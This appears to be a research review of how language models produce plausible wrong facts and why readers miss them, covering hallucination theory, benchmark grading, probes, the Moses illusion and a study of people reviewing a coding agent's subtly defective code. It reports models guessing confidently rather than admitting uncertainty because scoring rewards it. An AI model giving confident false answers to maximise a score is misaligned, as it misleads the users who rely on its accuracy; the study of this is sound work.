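- |V| is the number of valid responses. For a birthday there are two, the right date and "I don't know", against 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is about 0.005.
- δ measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training distribution that those statements make up.

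The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies that the model writes errors. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so a model whose judge accepts many false statements also writes many. If the judge rejects true statements that make up a tenth of the training distribution, and δ is small, then about a tenth of the model's output also consists of statements with a probability of at most 1/|E|. True statements can contribute at most |V|/|E| to that tenth, and the rest must be errors. The factor of 2 arises because half the statements in the judge's test are true and half are false.

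For example, if a model misjudges 10 per cent of statements about birthdays and δ is 0.01, it will get at least 18 per cent of birthdays wrong. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better just by rescaling some of its probabilities.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues link the error rate to how often each fact appears in the training text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts seen once indicates how many the model has never seen. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird is a new species is about 20 per cent. The exact theorem also subtracts a term that shrinks as the training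 set grows. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate in the birthday case is about 8 per cent with a million training examples and 18 per cent with a hundred million.

This also helps explain why the errors look so ordinary. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so mistakes in them disappear as models grow, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). A pet's birthday follows no such pattern, so a model can learn from millions of examples that a date belongs in a sentence and how to write one, and still have no information about which date is right.

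Besides missing facts, the way a model processes text can cause substitutions. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two alone. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of" and has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If "he" and "she" are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. When Kalai and colleagues asked a more recent model, DeepSeek-V3, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten tries. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

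### Why models guess

A model could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

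*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same flaw in four older benchmarks and distinguishes between multiple-choice and open questions. A blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options earns a quarter of a point on average. Guessing on an open question raises the expected score only if the model has at least some information about the answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. In the composer example, p is 0.55. With no penalty, the model should give its most probable city, for an expected score of 0.55. At t = 0.5, the penalty is 1 point and the expected score is 0.10, so the model should still answer. At t = 0.75, the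 penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2) and the expected score is −0.80, so the model should decline.

OpenAI reports results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows apply the penalties to those results.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
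| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher, although it made almost three times as many errors. With either penalty, it scores much lower than the other model, and both score below a program that always declines to answer.

### Objections to the guessing account

The theorem concerns how many errors a model makes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only plausible text for simplicity, so they assume that the errors are plausible. The explanation for that plausibility has to come from the patterns that models learn easily.

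The result about facts seen once treats each fact as random and unrelated to the others. Real facts are connected, and the connections can mislead a model. Cheang and colleagues give the example of a model that says Obama was born in Chicago. A lack of text is an unlikely cause, because Obama is one of the most written-about people in the world. His name and "Chicago" occur together so often that the model can give the city as his birthplace. The error resembles Norman's capture error, in which a strong habit takes over from a similar but rarer action.

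The claim about grading is harder to test. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but encourage developers to build models that guess. The size of that effect is unknown. The two models in the table differ in many ways besides their willingness to decline, and training on human ratings may also encourage guessing. Commercial pressure may discourage more cautious models too. In Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, the critic Xing argues that users want confident answers to any question and that guessing is cheaper for companies than careful work.

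The proposed remedy has had mixed results so far. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried stated thresholds on four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in Nature. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that all four declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored below a program that always declines.

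Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20 to 91 per cent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which should have made them decline more often, lowered the share by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the wording rather than the number. Even when Moon told them the probability that a given answer was correct, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold, they averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly).

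These results count against the idea that stating the rule in the prompt is enough. They are less informative about the main proposal, which is to change the scores that developers try to improve. But Moon trained one model on examples with stated thresholds. When the training covered four thresholds, the model answered less often as the threshold rose, though it still too often broke the rule it had been trained on.

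### Errors with the right answer in view

A gap in the training text can't explain an error when the correct item is in the model's input. *When Low CER is Not Enough* tested 17 text-recognition systems on 175 pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985, most of them typewritten reports. Four were traditional character-recognition programs, and the other 13 were vision-language models, which take an image as input and write out the text as a language model does.

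The vision-language models were mostly more accurate by the usual measure, the share of characters they got wrong. On a typical page the best of them had an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent for the best traditional program. But some replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another, usually where the scan was clearly legible. Such substitutions barely change the error rate. Printing "Cuba" for "Perú" on a page of 2,000 characters adds only 0.2 percentage points.

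The models' expectations about which names occur in such documents probably outweighed the image. Other errors in the study support this explanation. Where a patch of the scan contained nothing readable, different models filled it with different plausible words, although the researchers told models in their standard prompt not to invent text and to mark unreadable passages. One model, Surya, tended to turn unclear Spanish words into English ones. However, the researchers did not count the substitutions or examine the models' internal workings, so the study does not show how often such errors occur or exactly why.

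Models can also rely too heavily on the text in their prompt. In the first experiment in *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) planted a false statement, such as one naming Sydney as Australia's capital, among true ones and then asked about it. They compared pairs of small models trained on the same text, one using attention and the other a different mechanism for combining information. In the largest pair, the model with attention repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases and the other in 566. Both did so even for many facts they got right without the planted text. The prompt asked for answers based only on the text, so a model that repeated the falsehood was arguably following instructions. Still, a false statement in a retrieved document can evidently lead a model to give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have given the right one.

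### What follows the first error

Once a model has written a wrong item, it predicts the rest of the text partly from that item. For example, a model that has put a composer's birth in the wrong city may go on to name a conservatory there. A common explanation is that the model had the right answer available but must now continue from its own mistake.

Sadi and colleagues tested this in their second experiment. They asked three models 200 SimpleQA questions and kept 111 answers that stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and had the model continue. As a control, they replaced it with a different wrong fact. They also asked each question again from scratch.

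With the correct fact in place, the share of answers with at least one later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 per cent, but the control weakens this as evidence for the common explanation. Among the 97 answers that the model continued in both conditions, 45 per cent contained a later error after the correct fact and 39 per cent after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers asked the questions from scratch, the models got only 2 of the 111 right.

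On these questions, then, the models were not suppressing a right answer they could have given. Sadi and colleagues suggest that any replacement may break a chain of claims built on the original error, or that a fresh continuation may happen to contain fewer inventions. Their selection of answers makes the second possibility more likely, because they kept only answers with at least one claim that built on the error, and some improvement was to be expected from any second attempt. The questions were also obscure, whereas an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues used facts that the models did know, and the common explanation may still hold there. Almost two-thirds of the answers came from one model with 7 billion parameters.

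About half of the repaired answers still contained a later error, so an editor who corrects the first wrong name in a paragraph has good reason to check the rest.

### Whether the model "knows"

A model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text, may contain information that doesn't appear in its output. Researchers look for this information by training a small classifier, called a probe, to tell right answers from wrong ones using only the activations.

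Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct, using four models and ten datasets. The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one model, a probe at that point had an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia questions, compared with 0.75 for the best measure based on output probabilities. They also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. For some groups of questions that the model usually got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. In those cases, the activations contained information that favoured the right answer even though the model mostly produced a wrong one.

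However, a probe trained on one type of task rarely outperformed the output probabilities alone on another type. This is evidence against a single internal signal for truth that developers could read in any setting. Later work has extended the method but not settled the question. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models of up to 70 billion parameters to flag invented names, dates and citations in long texts. The probes also detected wrong answers in mathematics, which they had not been trained to do.

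Newer studies measure how much the activations add to what can be learned without them. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first combined the question, the answer, the output probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers into one score, and then added the activations. In a task where two models had to recall catalogue numbers for security weaknesses and attack techniques, the activations raised the AUROC by 0.004 or less. The score was already close to perfect, because the errors were numbers that don't exist and could often be recognized from the number alone. On multiple-choice questions, where a wrong answer is another option from the same list, the activations raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.85 for one model and by 0.04 to 0.81 for the other. The activations therefore helped more on the task that is closer to plausible substitution,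 but many errors were still hard to tell from correct answers.

Part of what a probe detects may just be the difficulty of the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined activations early in the reasoning, before the model had settled on an answer. Once the analysis controlled for difficulty, the activations added little when comparing answers to different questions. They could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain. According to *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026), it is still unclear where in the model this signal is best read and what carries it.

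The most important result on plausible substitutions comes from Cheang and colleagues, who divided wrong answers by how the model produced them. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the output changed. If it changed a lot, as one would expect when a model says Obama was born in Chicago, they classed the error as associated with the subject. If it changed little, as when a model says an unknown woman was born in Portland, they classed it as unassociated. Both errors replace one city with another, and a reader could not tell them apart.

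Associated and unassociated errors look very different inside the model. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, probes separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but the range for associated errors was only 0.58 to 0.69. The probability of the answer token had an AUROC of 0.49 on associated errors, no better than guessing. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on something it learned about the subject, which it does whether it gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago or Honolulu.

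Associated errors were also concentrated among well-known subjects, making up 14 per cent of answers about the most popular subjects and 1 per cent of those about the least popular. The study covers only two small models and one-line factual questions, and the boundary between the two classes of error depends on a threshold the researchers chose. But the classes also differed when the researchers trained the Llama model to decline. It declined 82 per cent of new unassociated cases after training on errors of that type, but only 33 per cent of new associated cases after training on associated errors.

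## Why readers overlook plausible errors

A reader who checked every name, date and number in a text would save little time by having someone else write it. Most people check selectively, which suggests a simple argument for why plausible substitutions escape them:

- Readers decide what to check by surface cues, such as an odd phrase, a misspelling or a hesitant tone.
- A plausible substitution gives no surface cue.
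- A reader will therefore check it only when checking everything.

The argument also assumes that a reader who looks closely will find the error. Psychologists have tested these claims in experiments unrelated to AI. They have good evidence that plausible substitutions attract little attention, and weaker evidence on how surface cues guide checking. They also found that people miss many such errors even when they know the right answer and expect errors.

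### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people usually answer "two", even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson documented this Moses illusion in 1981, and Speckmann and Unkelbach describe their experiments in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020). Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be distorted and have no answer. Four questions contained a wrong name, and participants who knew the facts still answered 52.3 per cent of them as if the name were right. In a second experiment, participants judged statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" as true or false, and accepted 26.5 per cent of the distorted ones.

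A third experiment varied the wrong name. The illusion disappeared when the name was Nixon. Later summaries give different rates for the other names. According to a table in Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, names related in meaning misled participants 33 per cent of the time. Names that only sounded similar misled them 13.5 per cent of the time, almost entirely because of one name.

Other researchers confirmed that similarity matters. In three Dutch studies that Büttner lists, people accepted 24 to 30 per cent of false statements when the wrong name was closely related to the right one, and 10 to 17 per cent when it was less closely related. In one of these studies, Van Oostendorp and Kok also had some people memorise pairs that linked the wrong name to other words in the statement. People with this training accepted 44 rather than 30 per cent of the false statements with closely related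 names, and 32 rather than 17 per cent of the others. A wrong name can therefore go unnoticed because people associate it with other words in the statement. Language models make some of their errors through similar associations, such as giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace, and readers may well make the same association.

The setting alone can also hide an error. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. In the versions Büttner lists, 26 to 46 per cent of people noticed that survivors should not be buried when the crash involved a plane, and 73 to 93 per cent when it involved a bicycle. People expect burials after a plane crash, so the question seems to make sense.

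### Why knowledge and effort help so little

*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) reviews evidence against three explanations for why people miss a wrong name in a question. People might notice the name and politely answer the question they think the speaker meant, they might never read it, or they might fail to recall the relevant fact. Much of the evidence comes from earlier experiments by Reder and Kusbit. People who had to ignore such distortions and answer the intended question were faster and more accurate than people who had to report them, so distortions seem hard to notice. People spent at least as long reading the wrong name when they missed it as when they caught it. Studying the facts beforehand made people answer faster and more accurately but did not help them detect distortions.

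Kamas and colleagues conclude that people compare a question with their memory only roughly. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, the match is good enough because Moses is a biblical figure, like Noah, and everything else in the question fits the story. This tolerance is useful in ordinary life because people rarely phrase a question in the exact words in which the listener remembers the fact.

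Reminders and rewards don't remove the illusion. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, with "can't say" as an option for each. The students still gave the illusory answer to 49 per cent of the distorted questions. In later experiments, money for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly. Instructions can have a larger effect. In a Dutch study listed in Büttner's table, the illusion rate was 18 per cent when the instructions stressed accuracy and 33 per cent when they gave speed equal weight.

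Extra time also helps somewhat. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) had 100 people answer each question twice, first within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, and then with no time limit. Accuracy on distorted questions rose from 20 to 36 per cent. On undistorted questions it was already 89 per cent at the first attempt, so ignorance explains few of the errors.

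In the same experiment, plausible substitutions evidently raised some doubt even in people who fell for them. When people missed the distortion in a question at the first attempt, their average confidence was 72 per cent, compared with 90 per cent when they answered a sound question correctly. But this doubt was concentrated in the answers they later corrected. When they kept the wrong answer, their initial confidence had been only slightly lower than on sound questions, and the difference was no longer statistically reliable once Beucler and colleagues excluded "don't know" responses. People were also more confident in their errors on the questions that fooled the most people.

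These readers mostly knew the correct fact, an advantage that many users of AI lack. Expertise reduces the illusion, according to Speckmann and Unkelbach's review, but ordinary knowledge offers limited protection. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, note that readers often accept a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean, even though they later show that they know it is the Pacific.

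### What readers' eyes do when they miss an error

Eye trackers record where people look and for how long, so they can show whether readers miss errors by skipping words. Huang and Staub (2021) review eye-tracking experiments in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* Most of the experiments test visible grammatical errors, which ought to be easier to catch than plausible substitutions. In one, people read sentences such as "Amanda jumped off the the swing and landed on her feet" mixed with twice as many ordinary sentences, and after each test sentence they said whether anything was wrong with it. A very similar experiment tested swapped words.

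| Error | Share of errors noticed |
|---|---|
| "The" repeated | 46% |
| "The" left out | 67% |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | about 86% |
| A noun repeated | about 90% |

Readers who looked directly at both copies of a repeated "the" still noticed only 66 per cent of the repetitions. They slowed down when they noticed the repetition, but when they missed it, they spent no longer on either copy than on the single "the" in a correct sentence and were no more likely to look back. The pattern was the same for swapped words. A missing "the" was a partial exception because readers slowed at the next noun whether or not they reported the error, though Huang and Staub suspect a flaw in that comparison.

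The most relevant result for plausible substitutions comes from Bohan and Sanford (2008), who studied errors of meaning like the one in the Moses question. According to Huang and Staub, Bohan and Sanford also found disrupted eye movements only when readers consciously detected the error.

Researchers disagree about why readers miss errors. In eye-tracking studies, skilled readers look directly at most words, and they tend to skip a predictable word only when that word is actually printed. These findings have largely refuted Kenneth Goodman's 1967 description of reading as a guessing game in which skilled readers sample a few words and fill in the rest.

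Mind wandering is another possible explanation. Schad and colleagues (2012) found signs of it before readers missed badly scrambled sentences. But in the experiments on small errors, people read at their normal pace in the sentences where they missed something. Faster readers missed somewhat more errors, but children of seven and eight, who read slowly and skipped few of the critical words, still noticed only 18 per cent of the repetitions of "the". They reported these repetitions no more often than they reported errors in correct sentences.

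Mirault, Snell and Grainger argue that readers process several words at once and lose track of their order. This could explain why readers miss swapped words, but it does not obviously explain why they miss an omitted one. In a preliminary experiment, Huang and Staub showed the words one at a time, which made their order unambiguous, and people still missed about 20 per cent of the swaps.

Huang and Staub favour an account by Gibson and colleagues in which readers infer what the writer probably meant. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an intended sentence, given the words on the page, is proportional to

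P(intended) × P(words on the page | intended)

"The mother gave the candle the daughter" makes sense if the writer left out "to" before "the daughter". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 per cent of writers would mean that the daughter received the candle and 1 per cent that the candle received the daughter. If writers leave out "to" one time in twenty, the sensible meaning scores 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 and the literal one 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, so the sensible meaning has a probability of 84 per cent. "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" has the sensible meaning only if the writer added "to" by mistake. If that happens one time in a thousand, the sensible meaning has a probability of only 9 per cent. Gibson and colleagues found that readers do repair the first sentence far more readily than the second.

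This account doesn't easily explain why eye movements show no trace of the error, because a reader who perceives an error and then corrects it should hesitate. Huang and Staub suggest that readers sometimes hold two or more words in mind before fitting them into the sentence, which would let them correct the error without slowing down. Nobody has fully tested this proposal yet.

The account suggests that readers can miss a plausible substitution in two ways. A reader who knows the story may silently read "Moses" as "Noah", and so believe the right thing but leave the error in the text. A reader who doesn't know the fact sees nothing wrong, because the sentence is plausible as written, and believes it.

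### Surface cues and suspicion

On average, readers' eyes slow down almost as soon as they reach a word that breaks the grammar or sense of a sentence. It is harder to show that fluent writing makes readers check the facts less.

Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, tested this by changing only the font. They gave 32 students the Moses question in either clear black type or a grey script. With the clear type, 88 per cent answered "two", compared with 53 per cent with the script. In a second experiment, 60 students read a question that named Joshua, instead of Jonah, as the man who was swallowed. The error was missed by 47 per cent of those who read the clear type and 23 per cent of those who read the script.

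But the hard-to-read script also hurt performance on a question that contained no error. In the first experiment, 88 per cent of participants who read the clear type correctly named Switzerland as the country famous for cuckoo clocks and pocket knives, compared with 53 per cent of those who read the script. The script made people distrust their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. Song and Schwarz infer that easy-to-read text feels familiar, so readers don't scrutinize it.

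The samples were small, and each student saw only one distorted question. A related finding, that hard-to-read fonts help people solve trick problems in mathematics, has since failed to replicate. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled 17 studies and found no effect. The font experiments therefore offer only modest support for the idea that readers use surface cues to decide how carefully to check.

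Spreadsheet research suggests that what people are looking for may also affect which errors they find. Howe and Simkin asked people to inspect a spreadsheet for errors that included wrong dates and misspelled labels. When Bishop and McDaid ran a similar study, their participants caught far fewer of these clerical errors. Panko suggests this may be because nobody had explicitly told them to look for such errors.

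### Slips, mistakes and omissions

People catch some kinds of their own errors more often than others. Panko describes a study by Allwood (1984), which recorded 327 errors by students solving mathematical problems. About six in ten were errors of execution, such as a wrong calculation, and the students caught 83 per cent of these as they worked. They caught 48 per cent of errors in choosing a solution method and 25 per cent of higher-level mathematical errors. They never noticed that they had skipped a step, so skipped steps rose from 9 per cent of all errors made to 29 per cent of those left at the end.

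In Reason's terms, Allwood's students caught most of their slips, far fewer of their mistakes and none of their lapses. The high catch rate for slips is relevant to plausible substitutions, because a miscalculated figure is often a wrong number in place of the right one. But the students had an advantage over reviewers because they knew what they had meant to do and could compare the result with that intention. Someone reading another person's work, or a model's, sees only the result.

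Research on spreadsheets shows how well people check finished work. According to Panko's summary, people make an error in about 10 per cent of the formulas they enter. They correct at least half of these before they finish, and inspectors then find a majority of the rest. Inspectors catch far fewer omissions than other errors. Experience helped in Bishop and McDaid's study, where professionals found more formula errors and broken rules than students did.

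An error can survive even after someone notices it. Panko and Halverson watched teams build spreadsheets and saw that they often ignored a member who warned of certain errors. They named these Cassandra errors, after the prophetess whom nobody believed. A plausible wrong figure could easily become one, because it looks no worse than the figure a colleague proposes instead.

### The threshold for flagging an error

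A reviewer may miss an error because it is hard to tell from correct text, or because the reviewer requires strong evidence before flagging anything. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion, and that the reviewer flags every item above a threshold. In the simplest version, suspicion of correct items follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suspicion of errors follows the same curve shifted right by d′, the discriminability.

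With the threshold at c, the catch rate is Φ(d′ − c) and the false alarm rate is Φ(−c), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. In an invented example, a reviewer sets the threshold at 1.75, and discriminability (d′) is 3.0 for garbled sentences, 1.5 for clumsy errors and 0.5 for plausible substitutions.

| | Threshold 1.75 | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled sentences caught (d′ = 3.0) | 89% | 98% | 99% |
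| Clumsy errors caught (d′ = 1.5) | 40% | 69% | 84% |
| Plausible substitutions caught (d′ = 0.5) | 11% | 31% | 50% |
| Correct items wrongly flagged | 4% | 16% | 31% |

The same reviewer, applying the same care to both, catches eight times as many garbled sentences as plausible substitutions. In a report with 990 correct items and 10 plausible substitutions, lowering the reviewer's threshold for flagging errors from 1.75 to 0.5 raises the errors caught from about 1 to 5, but it also raises false alarms from about 40 to 305.

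We can estimate real readers' discriminability in the same way. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's first experiment, students chose "can't say" for 39 per cent of the distorted questions and 11 per cent of the sound ones. If the model holds, their discriminability was about 1.0, which is between the values for clumsy errors and plausible substitutions in the example.

Some apparent improvements in detection occur only because readers become readier to call something wrong. Kamas and colleagues had students study facts with either the critical word in capitals ("NOAH took two animals of each kind into the ark") or the answer in capitals ("TWO"). Students later caught 75 per cent of distorted questions after studying "NOAH" and 63 per cent after studying "TWO". But they also rejected slightly more sound questions after studying "NOAH", 4 per cent instead of 3, and their ability to tell the two kinds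 of question apart did not differ reliably. Kamas and colleagues concluded that capitalizing the critical word had made students readier to call any question distorted, although the evidence for that shift also fell just short of statistical significance.

Other changes may be more effective. In a later experiment by the same researchers, listed by Büttner, participants caught 59 per cent of the distortions after answering a question that stressed how the right and wrong items differ, and 47 per cent after answering an irrelevant question.

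### When errors are rare

A reviewer who wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible should raise the threshold when errors are rare. If a share p of the items are wrong and both kinds of wrong decision count equally, the best threshold is

c = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

For a discriminability of 1.5, the best threshold is 0.75 when half the items are wrong, and the reviewer catches 77 per cent of the errors. When 10 per cent are wrong, the best threshold rises to 2.2 and the catch rate falls to 24 per cent. When 1 per cent are wrong, the threshold is 3.8 and the catch rate is 1 per cent. Missing an error usually does more harm than a false alarm, which justifies a lower threshold, but the reviewer still tends to miss errors when they are rare.

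People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

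Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected that searchers missed rare targets only because they had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it too quickly. When searchers could correct their last response, the effect largely disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder images and found that searchers still missed many rare targets despite the chance to correct. The effect also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers there, compared with 12 per cent when they read the same images as a separate set.

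There is less evidence for this effect in reading than in searching a picture for a tool. In the experiments in *Memory and the Moses illusion* (2010), participants caught errors more often when more of the questions contained them. Huang and Staub describe a similar finding by Gibson and colleagues, whose readers were less inclined to mentally replace an odd sentence with a sensible one when many of the surrounding sentences were implausible. If the same holds for longer documents, readers will become somewhat worse at catching a writer's remaining errors as the writer becomes more accurate.

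### Relying on a machine

People may also trust work too much when it comes from a machine. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means letting the system's output replace one's own search for evidence. This bias leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they follow its advice despite contrary evidence.

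*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested students in a simulated flight task. All of them had gauges, and some also had an automated aid that alerted them to events. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, these students responded to the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, the students who had it followed the advice in about 65 per cent of cases, although the gauges contradicted it.

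*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it. People also seem to become more complacent when a system's reliability is constant than when it varies.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki have questioned how much of this behaviour should be called complacency. Someone who seldom checks a system that seldom fails will miss some failures even if their strategy is sensible. To demonstrate complacency, an experimenter must show that people check less than they should, given the effort of checking and the harm an error would do, and many experiments count only the misses. The students in the flight simulator could also settle any doubt by glancing at a gauge that was always right. A reader of AI output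 has to find and read a source, which takes much longer, so even a sensible reader will check less often.

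## Experiments with people checking AI output

Several recent studies gave people AI output containing errors that the researchers had planted or already knew about. Experiments with trick questions and simulated gauges are less direct evidence of how people handle a language model's errors. The researchers need to know what the errors are because reviewers' ratings don't show what the reviewers missed. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), for example, software engineering students judged 962 AI outputs and called 82 per cent of them perfect, 17 per cent slightly flawed and 0.5 per cent seriously wrong, but we can't tell from these ratings whether the students were right or overlooked many errors. Most of the studies with known errors cover hidden errors in general, only some of which are plausible substitutions.

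### Programmers and silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks. A coding agent, a model that writes and edits files by itself, wrote the code for each task. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks that everyone had to run. In the remaining two it had a visible defect, which made the checks fail and produced a comment explaining the problem. The instructions said the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They did one task of each type, saw how their solutions had fared, and then did three more.

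Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They also rated their confidence that the code met every requirement, and gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79 per cent) where the silent defect remained. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, and confidence stayed high in the second round, after they had seen their earlier results.

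Self-described beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, but the choice of task mattered even more than skill.

| Task | What the code should do | What the silent defect did | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
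| Conflicts | Merge overlapping classes in the same room | Used "≤" for "<", so back-to-back classes merged too | 1 of 12 |
| Attendance | Remove repeated check-ins to the same class | Dropped members' check-ins to any second class | 3 of 12 |
| Equipment | Keep each machine's latest reading | Kept the reading listed first | 4 of 12 |
| Waitlist | Keep each member's earliest request | Kept the request listed first | 5 of 11 |
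| Tags | Treat "HIIT" and "hiit" as one tag | Separated them again when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Billing | Subtract refunds from the total | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |

The clearest plausible substitution is in Conflicts, where one comparison sign replaced another, and only one of 12 participants fixed it. Equipment and Waitlist also qualify, because the code chose an entry by its place in the list instead of its time. Participants fixed 10 of 35 defects in these three tasks and 18 of 36 in the others. However, the Billing defect could also count as a substitution, since the code treated refunds like cancellations. Moving Billing to the first group makes the rates 40 and 38 per cent. The study therefore shows that people miss many hidden errors, but not whether they miss plausible substitutions more often than other kinds.

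### Where the checking broke down

Suppose a member in the billing task has an approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40. The total should be zero, but the faulty code gives $40. A participant who only reran the example from the task brief might never see this error. A test with a cancelled charge would check a real requirement, but the code would pass because it handled cancellations correctly. A successful reviewer had to read the refund logic or run a test that included a refund, notice that $40 was wrong, correct the code and test it again.

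Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 silent-defect tasks through these stages, using recordings of what participants typed, ran and asked.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Had a silent defect | 71 |
| Participant did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Participant examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Participant produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognized the defect | 30 |
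| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects, one through a generic check and one by reading the code. In total, they identified 32 of the 71 defects, a catch rate of 45 per cent, and fixed 28. In 29 of the 43 failures to fix a defect, they never examined anything specific to the task. They relied on the required checks alone in 6 of these, and in the other 23 they did something generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 5 other failures, they tested for the wrong risk. In 5 more, the result that revealed the defect was on the screen, but they didn't see that it was wrong. In the last 4, they saw the defect but failed to fix it.

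In more than nine tasks out of ten, participants looked beyond the passing checks without any prompt, though some did treat those checks as proof that the code was right, as one of them explained afterwards. Most of the failures came from checks that could not have exposed the defect. The simple argument about surface cues, that readers pass over a plausible error because nothing prompts them to check, therefore needs some revision.

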